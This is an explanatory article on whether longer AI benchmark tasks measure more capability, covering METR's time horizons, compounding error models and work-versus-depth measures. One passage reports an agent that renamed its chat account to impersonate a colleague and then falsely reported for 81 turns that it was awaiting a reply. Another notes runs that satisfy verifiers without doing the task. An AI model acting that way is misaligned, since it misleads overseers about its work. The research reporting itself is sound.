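# When longer benchmark tasks stop measuring more capability

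## What do long-task benchmarks claim to measure?

A long-task benchmark is a set of problems, most of them in software, that would each take a skilled person hours or days. The AI model is given a working computer and can act until it finishes or runs out of time, and an automatic check determines whether it solved the problem. Older benchmarks typically asked a model questions and compared its answers with a key.

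AI developers and evaluators commonly treat success on longer tasks as a sign of greater capability, and safety decisions depend on this interpretation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to measured capabilities. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If a task can grow longer without requiring more ability, such decisions may be based on the wrong measure.

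### One task, from instruction to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a task called munge_data in its test suite. The task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, using conversion rules that must be inferred from example files. METR rates it at 56 minutes of human time.

A language model can only read and write text, so it needs a program around it to do the same job. This program, called the harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, and enforces limits on turns, time and text. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness called Terminus-2. Each reply from the model contains a batch of commands, which may be a whole script with branches and loops. The harness runs the batch and returns the output, shortened if it is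 very long. Each such exchange is a turn. On munge_data, an agent might print the example files in its first turn, write a script in its second, and run the script on the examples in its third to see where the results differ.

An agent is a model together with its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, instead uses "agent" for only the model and the way it is prompted. That distinction is reasonable, since the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness. But under either definition, a benchmark score measures the model and harness together.

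When the agent stops, a verifier checks whether it succeeded. If the task was to write a conversion script, the verifier could run the script on fresh data and compare the output with the correct result. Verifiers are often strict. In the format Huang and colleagues describe, a run passes only if it passes every check, in every stage if the task has several. Since the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, evaluators run it several times and report the pass rate, the share of runs that pass.

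### Six things called length

People call munge_data a 56-minute task, but an agent could in principle read all the examples in one turn and write the finished script in the next. Whether the task is long depends on which kind of length you mean. The table lists the six most important kinds, using Huang and colleagues' definitions of work and depth.

| Kind of length | Unit | What changes it besides the assignment |
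|---|---|---|
| Human time | Hours that a skilled person needs | The person's skill and knowledge of the project |
| Turns taken | Exchanges between model and computer in an actual run | The model's habits and its mistakes |
| Minimum actions, or work | Operations still needed when one already knows the state of the environment | How one counts an operation |
| Stages | Parts of the task with a check of their own | Where the task's author draws the lines |
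| Depth | Turns that must happen in sequence, because each depends on reading an earlier output | How much one reply can hold |
| Tokens of history | Text (in word fragments called tokens) that has piled up during the run | Wordy tools, wordy models, summarising by the harness |

These measures can give very different results for a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run had 98 actions over 22 minutes, but it changed the outside world only twice, by renaming the account and sending the misdirected message.

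Most of those turns came from the agent's failure, not from the demands of the job. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and note that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports averages of 239 turns, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes per run across 17 models. The mean pass rate was 6.4%, so these averages mostly describe failed runs. They show how long the models kept trying, but give little indication of how many turns a competent agent would need.

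Token counts are no better as a measure of difficulty. Wang and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench with RE-Bench. Vending-Bench simulates a vending business, and its runs exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple. RE-Bench sets machine-learning research problems with a time limit of up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues add that a long task does not necessarily require a model that can read a long text at once. A harness can summarise earlier steps so that the task fits in a short context window, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later.

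Human time has a clear advantage over these alternatives because it does not depend on which AI takes the test. Evaluators can therefore use it to compare models that are years apart and work in quite different ways.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it in three steps.

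METR first times people on the tasks. For the original 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, at a suite of about 170 tasks. The testers on the longer tasks were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and on most of those longer tasks they earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's human time is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits how much one very slow tester can raise the average. For tasks with no usable attempt, METR uses estimates.

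AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. METR converts every result to a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark represents human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the verifier without doing the task, and re-score them.

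The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's passes and fails. Write *p* for the chance of success, *t* for the task's human time and *h* for the agent's horizon. The curve that Kwa and colleagues fit then amounts to

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the odds of success. When a task's human time equals the horizon, the odds are even, which is what the 50% refers to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A task a quarter as long thus came with odds of four to one, so β was about 1 for this model, and the same curve gives it odds of one to four, a 20% chance, on a task of four hours. Only *h* and β are free to vary. The 80% figure is therefore not a separate measurement, and better results on hard tasks can even lower it.

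METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean an even chance of success on every task near that length. Tasks that take humans the same time evidently differ a good deal in how hard they are for an AI.

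In a January note on misreadings of the horizon, METR (2026) described it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A common misreading is that the horizon is the length of time an AI can work unattended. It has little to do with running time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The labour must be serial, so METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. How well the tasks in METR's suite meet this standard is an empirical question.

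The measurements have the least support for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 were rated at eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of those. Since May, METR's page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The scale itself is also open to question, because Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*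 (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with anxiety and intelligence, because they had no independent measure of these traits to check a test against. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed justifying such tests indirectly. Researchers use a theory of the trait to predict how scores should relate to other things they can observe, then check whether the predictions hold. The trait is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of it. Samuel Messick later stressed that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

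Salaudeen and colleagues apply this tradition to AI. They distinguish a criterion, which evaluators can observe directly, from a construct, which they can only infer. "This agent passes 40% of the tasks in the suite" is a claim about a criterion, and a correct count settles it. "This agent can carry a long project through to the end" is a claim about a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what evaluators measured, the more evidence they need. A later version of METR's paper is titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Adding "Software" narrows the claim considerably and brings it closer to what the suite contains.

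Messick named two ways a test can fail, one of which is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the intended ability affects the scores. Harness limits can cause this. *T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, used Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench as one of its three tests and describes a harness that allows at most 60 turns and one hour of work. The benchmark's own study used the same harness program, and its average run took 239 turns and almost an hour and a half. Unless the *T1* team relaxed its limits for this benchmark, an agent could lose points because it works in small steps or because its computer responds slowly. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants to measure how efficiently an agent works, but it distorts a measure of whether the agent can finish a long job at all.

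Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which the test leaves out an important part of the ability. METR concedes in its January note that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained and none involves a back-and-forth with a person, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. Judgement is another likely gap. Newsroom America reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations in the November update, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A suite containing only coding problems with automatic checks could not have revealed this weakness, however long the problems were.

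Under "construct validity" Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a test captures all components of the construct and only those, which covers both faults. They place four other types of validity beside it:

- Content validity asks whether the test covers the relevant cases, for instance whether a suite of long tasks includes the kinds of long work that people care about.
- Criterion validity asks whether scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome, such as how much useful work an agent does once a company employs it.
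- External validity asks whether a result survives a change of setting, say from a prepared test machine to a company's own code.
- Consequential validity asks what happens when people act on the scores.

### How benchmark makers have handled validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic review of current benchmark practice. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and a first screening by a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then checked these by hand, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered 21 questions about each.

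The first weakness was in the definitions. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned a contested concept, one with many possible definitions or no clear one. About 61% of the papers treated what they measured as a composite of several abilities, and the reviewers give "agentic capabilities" as an example. The ability to complete a long task is surely a composite too. An agent has to plan, keep track of what it has done, notice errors and know when to stop, and a single pass rate can't show which of these caused a failure.

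Sampling was even less rigorous. A benchmark's tasks represent a much larger set of possible tasks, so it matters how they were chosen. Of the papers, 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand, and another 27.0% did so in part. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

The choice of tasks can change a headline result, as METR's revision of its own suite shows. With the enlarged suite, the estimated doubling time for horizons, counted from 2023 onwards, fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the changed tasks and to chance variation between runs. It thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and called this a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. The two estimates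 of the doubling time are statistically compatible and both imply fast growth, but a drop of about a fifth is large for a change that came largely from the choice of tasks.

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. METR does publish intervals, and they are wide. The January revision put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A reader who saw only the 320-minute estimate could easily mistake a small lead over another model for a real difference.

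Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers papers only through 2024, before most of today's long-task benchmarks existed, and many of the tests those papers describe are short questions with short answers. The finding may still apply to long-task benchmarks, because their makers come from the same research culture and what they are trying to measure is harder to define than most benchmark targets.

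Suppose an agent passes half of a benchmark's one-hour tasks, and its successor a year later passes half of the eight-hour ones. The successor isn't necessarily far more capable, because an eight-hour task might consist of eight unrelated one-hour jobs, or of one hour of hard thinking followed by seven hours of typing that takes an AI almost no time. The evaluators might also have raised the limit on turns in the meantime. What must be true for success on a longer task to mean more capability?

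## How much of the drop on longer tasks is only more chances to fail?

An agent can do worse on long tasks even when no part of them is harder than a short task. If it occasionally makes a mistake and any mistake ruins the result, a task with more steps gives it more chances to fail. A success rate that falls with length is therefore weak evidence that long tasks require an ability that short ones don't test. It helps to know first how much the success rate would fall from these mistakes alone.

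### The fall that slips alone would produce

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. Suppose also that failures are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing is then p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round to find the length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

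n = log(s) / log(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 45 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |

Halving the per-step error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given success rate. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy does this, though it looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how short benchmarks can show slowing progress while horizons keep growing exponentially. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and halving the error rate every seven months would be enough to produce that trend.

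Real agents break all the assumptions, and the breaks pull in different directions.

The formula p^n uses the same success rate for every step of every task. Suppose instead that the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half the tasks in a suite and 98% of the time on the other half. If every task has 100 steps, the agent passes 90% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 52% overall. If every step had the average of those two success rates, it would pass 35%. Success on a mixture of tasks therefore falls more slowly than p^n, even if the formula holds exactly within each task.

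Errors and outcomes also aren't independent. An error early in a run can make later errors more likely, which makes the success rate drop faster as tasks get longer. Separate runs of the same task also tend to have the same outcome, as GPT-5's did on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only one task in 32. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same outcome throughout, compared with about 60% predicted under independence.

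This agreement affects what "more chances to fail" means. A longer task can give the agent more chances to make a random slip, which a second attempt would probably avoid, and more chances to meet an obstacle that it fails to get past on every attempt. Such an obstacle does reveal a missing ability, but a short task built around the same obstacle would reveal it more efficiently.

Finally, agents can repair mistakes by reading error messages, running tests and trying again. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error that led to failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. No response removed the faulty state in any of the 95 runs. However, the study cannot show how common recovery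 is, or justify assuming that it never happens, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which an agent made the same kind of error and fixed it would have ended as successes and been left out.

### Ord's half-life

METR's data record human time and not steps, but the same idea carries over. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis calls this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive isotope, and the agent's 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

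chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

In the model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An hour of work has the same chance of failure whether it contains one subtask or sixty.

The constant-hazard model has only one free parameter per agent, so it makes testable predictions. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons at 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's March 2026 figures were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The predicted 0.32 lies between these two ratios, so the measured ratio is too unstable to confirm or refute the constant-hazard model.

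Ord found that the exponential curve fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's curve, which has two free parameters. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. The exponential curve fitted human results less well. Humans succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same slow decline, and that a mixture of tasks could produce it for AI agents.

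In February 2026 he changed his mind. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the half-life model when *k* = 1. The hazard falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

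The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large one far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons some twenty times as long. Ord therefore called these high-reliability horizons "deeply uncertain", a serious limitation because much useful work needs such reliability.

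### What repeated runs add

The success curve doesn't establish that hazards fall within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord's remark about mixtures anticipated. In the suite above, the hazard within each task is constant. But the agent fails most of the hard tasks once they get long, so the passes at long lengths come increasingly from easy tasks, and the hazard appears to fall when success is plotted against length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a general version of this. When METR's curve has a slope β of 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. More data of the same kind would therefore not show whether hazards within a task fall, stay constant or rise.

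Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Passing a one-hour task twice then means surviving two hours at that task's hazard, so the share of one-hour tasks that an agent passes on both of two runs should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it passes on a single run. The two-hour share should be higher if the hazard falls during a task, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and lower if the hazard rises.

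Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, and it showed a falling hazard for none of the models. For the five most capable models in the original release, it pointed to a rising hazard. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to exclude faults shared by runs that METR had launched together. In the enlarged 2026 suite, Zhao could make this comparison for five leading models, and three showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard.

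The test depends on several assumptions that are impossible to verify from the data. The most doubtful is that the spread of difficulty per minute is the same for short and long tasks. If long tasks are harder minute for minute, the test will show a rising hazard even when the agent's reliability stays constant during a run. Zhao acknowledges this and concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish the two explanations. The half-life model is therefore still a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon, but no analysis of METR's curve has established why success declines on longer tasks.

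### The same step, again and again

Sinha and colleagues ran the kind of experiment Zhao asks for, using a deliberately trivial task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan (which word comes next) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so a longer task only repeated the same step more times.

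Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them in this test, the chance of having made no mistakes in the totals fell below 50% within 15 turns. An agent with a constant 99% success rate per turn would take 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do the step.

Compounding could not explain all of this decline. The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake did not count against later turns. If *p* were constant, this score would have stayed flat, but it fell as the task went on.

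To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, some models did worse than at the start, so the accumulated text itself did some harm, though models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this problem. The result is consistent with earlier experiments, cited in Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in which models lost accuracy on longer inputs even when the added material was whitespace. Accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and being larger did not protect a model from this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

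The effect disappeared in Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each new turn without looking back at their old answers. Hiding old turns from a non-thinking model also helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to re-check their earlier work did not reliably help, because some ran out of room for text and others made new arithmetic errors while checking.

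On this task, extra chances to fail explained only part of the drop, and a change in how models work removed the rest. It is harder to say whether the same happens in real projects. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA (research questions that need tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. These are rough judgements of similarity, and they were not tested by altering the models' histories. The models also date from 2025, and leading agents now routinely reason before they act.

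### Comparing a whole task with its stages

Real tasks do not consist of one step repeated, so an evaluator has to estimate *p* some other way. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to estimate it from separate sets of short and long tasks. They tested ten open models on 396 tasks, grouped into four bands by estimated human time. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones, they predicted a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but observed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of the short tasks, which predicts 28.6% on tasks twice as long, but it passed only 12.1%. They concluded that success falls faster than compounding alone would predict.

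That conclusion depends on the exponent. Their short tasks take a person up to five minutes and their long ones take 30 to 120 minutes, so a long task is at least six times as long. Raising 0.758 to the sixth power gives 19%, which is below the observed rate. Even with their exponent of four, DeepSeek V3 should have passed 74% of the long tasks, but it passed 84.8%. The drop also depended on the type of work, which neither calculation takes into account. Between the shortest and longest bands, average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. No exponent is correct, because the long tasks were not made out of the short ones.

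Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a stricter comparison, in which the short tasks are stages of the long one. The evaluator first divides the task into stages with a check for each. The agent then attempts each stage separately, starting from a prepared checkpoint at which all the earlier stages are complete. Multiplying the success rates *q* gives the product baseline:

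P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The same agent, in the same harness, also attempts the whole task from the beginning. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of predicted success over observed success:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

Suppose an agent has to make four independent repairs to a program and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. The baseline for completing all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If the agent completes the full task only 10% of the time, about a quarter of the baseline, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

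Taking logarithms also gives the share of the drop that comes only from more chances to fail. The total loss in the example is −ln(0.10), or 2.30. Compounding accounts for −ln(0.41), or 0.89, which is 39% of the total. The residual is the other 61%.

If the evaluator can check the stages during full runs as well, the residual splits up further. Write *r* for the agent's success rate at a stage of the full run, given that it passed all the earlier ones. Then

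Γ = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + … + ln(qₙ/rₙ)

Peng and colleagues give illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. The largest shortfall is at the third, where success drops from 80% to about 44%. The trouble may have started earlier, for instance if a careless second repair passed its own check but left the code in a state that made the third repair difficult.

The comparison needs a lot of runs. If *m* is the number of runs at a stage and *m₀* the number of full runs, the variance of the estimated residual is approximately

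the sum over stages of (1 − q) / (m·q), plus (1 − P_observed) / (m₀·P_observed)

With 50 runs at each of the four repairs and 50 full runs, the stages contribute 0.02 to the residual's variance and the full runs contribute 0.18. The 95% interval for the residual is then about 0.5 to 2.3, so even the rough size of the effect would be uncertain. With six full runs, the agent would fail all six more often than not, which would leave the residual undefined. The formula also treats all these estimates as independent, but runs on the same task are usually correlated, so Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks to get the interval.

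A large residual shows that the full run went worse than the stages predicted, but it does not show why. Starting an agent at a checkpoint changes several things at once. The agent gets clean files instead of its own and a short history instead of a long one. It may learn that a particular stage exists, which it would have to work out for itself in the full task. It may also get more total time if each stage has its own budget. To test one of these explanations, an evaluator has to change that feature alone, for example by clearing the history during full runs, and see whether the gap closes. Different but equally reasonable checkpoints could even give residuals of opposite sign. Peng and colleagues accept that their proposal would be much weaker if this happened often and nobody could say which checkpoints were right.

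### Results in both directions

*Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a robot's success on each stage of a task with its success on the whole task. The robot had to grasp, insert and rotate in an assembly task with a wrench and a screw. When each stage started from a state prepared by an expert program, the robot succeeded 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts 90% success on the full task, but the robot completed it only 54.5% of the time. Compounding therefore explains about a sixth of the loss on a logarithmic scale.

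The researchers then trained the robot with an added reward for finishing each stage in a way that would help the next. Its success at grasping and inserting, tested separately, went down slightly, but success on the full task rose to 85.6%, close to 87%, the product of the new stage success rates. So in this case the residual reflected a distinct skill, leaving things in a good state for the next stage, that separate tests of each stage had missed. The system was a robot controller, not a language agent, but a programmer has a similar problem when code that passes its current tests makes later changes harder.

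In contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found that agents passed long chains of tasks more often than their results on single segments predicted. The benchmark tests agents on chains of requests to software services, and agents also attempt the segments of these chains alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments on average, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Across all models, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. For chains of two segments, the average prediction was almost exactly right.

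| Case | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four repairs (invented example) | 41% | 10% | +1.41 |
| Robot assembly, original training | 90% | 54.5% | +0.50 |
| Robot assembly, rewarded for preparing the next stage | 87% | 85.6% | +0.02 |
| Chains of 20 service requests, all models | 41.4% | 74.4% | −0.59 |

Agents that beat the product baseline may have recovered from errors or learned from earlier segments, but the scoring also made the chains easier. A single segment has to pass all its own checks, while a full chain has to pass only the final check and the earlier checks that later steps depend on. An agent could therefore pass a chain despite making an error that would have failed the segment alone. *APIFlow-Bench* acknowledges this but does not say how much of the gap above the baseline the easier scoring explains. The result shows that p^n can greatly overstate the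 drop, but it is poor evidence of how well agents recover from errors.

Very few other studies allow this calculation. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, two coding benchmarks, found that agents do much worse when they have to build on their own earlier code, but neither multiplied its stage results to predict the result for the whole task. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law. They add that long runs tend to either go well or derail completely, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

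### Is reliability an ability of its own?

If compounding explained the whole drop, there would be a good case that long tasks measure nothing new. Two agents with step success rates of 99% and 99.5% would pass a 138-step task 25% and 50% of the time. The task magnifies a half-point gap into what looks like a large difference in ability, but it can never reverse the agents' order. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how strong this magnification can be. When models could reason and had to add up all the numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy and Claude-4 Sonnet managed 432. On the simple formula, those lengths correspond to step success rates of 99.990% and 99.948%.

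Magnifying the difference between agents does not reduce the amount of testing needed either. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 99% and 99.5% agents at the usual significance level, evaluators need about 4,700 single steps from each. With 69-step tasks, they need about 83 runs from each, or 5,700 steps. If evaluators can test the steps separately and compounding is the only effect of length, long tasks measure the same thing less efficiently.

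Even if the drop comes only from more chances to fail, it still matters, because people almost always need the whole task done. A company that asks an agent to move a database needs all of it moved, and an attacker who gets through nine of ten defences has not got in. At 300 steps, an agent with 99% success per step finishes 5% of the time and one with 99.9% finishes 74% of the time, so only the second can usually do the job. Peng and colleagues agree that success on the full task is what matters for deployment. They object only to treating a low score as proof of a particular weakness, such as poor memory or planning.

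The reply is right in practice, though some users need more reliability than others. An attacker who can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked needs much less than a company does. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 64% chance of at least one success. But retrying helps only when failures are random, and the agreement between repeated runs in METR's data suggests that many aren't. Retrying is also less useful when a failed attempt alerts the defender.

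A company needs an agent to succeed every time. Khanal and colleagues cite results from a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in one attempt, but only 25% in every one of eight attempts. Their own data also suggest that short tests can miss differences in reliability. Qwen3 30B passed 76% of the short tasks and 34% of the longest ones, while Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 74% and 56%. More chances to fail could not alone have put Mistral's model so far ahead. But the longest tasks also involved different work, so the reversal might reflect other skills rather than reliability.

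So reliability over many steps is worth measuring even when it involves no new skill, as long as the agent has to do the steps one by one. The model in the running-total experiment had to, because it had no tools. With a computer, the same model could write a few lines of code that add ten thousand numbers as reliably as ten.

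## How can a task take many steps without being hard?

The same shortcut works on many jobs that look long. Peng and colleagues compare two programming jobs. In one, an agent renames a hundred files. In the other, a database migration, it changes the schema (the definition of what the database stores), then the storage code, the interface other programs use to reach the data, and finally the client program that uses the interface. The renaming has a hundred separately checkable parts, and the migration has four. But an agent can send all hundred renaming commands in one turn, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the rest. In the migration, a bad decision about the schema may go unnoticed until the client breaks.

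Counted in steps, the renaming is 25 times as long as the migration. An agent takes 100 turns to do the renaming if it renames one file at a time, but only 1 if it sends every command at once.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, try to keep an agent's habits from affecting the measure of task length by counting the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. They call this the intrinsic horizon, and they put it at eight for the web task of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. This count excludes wasted steps, but a hundred renames still register as a long task. An evaluator needs a second measure to tell the renaming from the migration.

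### Work and depth

Huang and colleagues take both of their measures from parallel computing, which distinguishes the total number of operations in a program from the number that must run one after another.

Work counts the operations needed when the state of the computer is known. Formally,

W* = the minimum of |a| over all command sequences *a* that complete the task

where |a| counts lines, with one command or one line of file content to a line. Because the starting state is known, the agent has nothing to look up, so exploring and recovering from surprises add nothing to work.

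Depth counts the turns that must happen in sequence. Formally,

D* = min over strategies π of ( max over starting states *e* of n(π, e) )

Here a strategy π is a rule for choosing the next batch of commands from the instructions and all the output so far, and n(π, e) is the number of turns π needs from starting state e. The starting states all fit the instructions but differ in details the instructions leave open, such as file contents, software versions and default settings. A strategy's worst case is the most turns it needs from any of these states, and the depth is the lowest worst case of any strategy. Because the depth is based on the worst case, an agent can't reduce it by guessing correctly which version of a program is installed.

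If the instructions for the renaming job list every old and new name, the work is about a hundred commands and the depth is one. If the agent has to read the files to choose a fitting name for each, it needs at least one more turn, but far fewer than a hundred. If the new names follow a simple pattern, the work is only a loop of a few lines.

A step can depend on an earlier one without adding depth. A script can feed the result of its first command into its second, or act differently depending on whether it finds version 5 or version 6 of a program. The agent needs a new turn only when the model has to read something it could not provide for in advance, such as an unfamiliar error message or code that it must patch. The database migration has a chain of four stages, which is what Peng and colleagues mean by "dependency depth". Its depth in Huang and colleagues' sense might be only two, if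 an agent could read all the relevant code in one turn and write four correct changes in the next. That depth would be much greater if some old records turned out not to fit the new schema, and repairing them exposed another problem in the storage code.

### Measuring depth with turn caps

Nobody can search through every possible strategy, so both measures have to be estimated. For work, Huang and colleagues count the lines of the task's reference solution, leaving out blank lines and comments. For depth they use turn-capped evaluation, which goes as follows:

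1. An agent attempts the task twice without a cap, apart from a general limit of 150 turns. If it fails both times, the task gets no estimate.
2. The evaluators choose the lowest cap from the list 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. They state it in the instructions and advise the agent to batch its commands.
3. The harness stops the agent once it has used that many turns, and the verifier grades the computer in whatever state the agent has left it.
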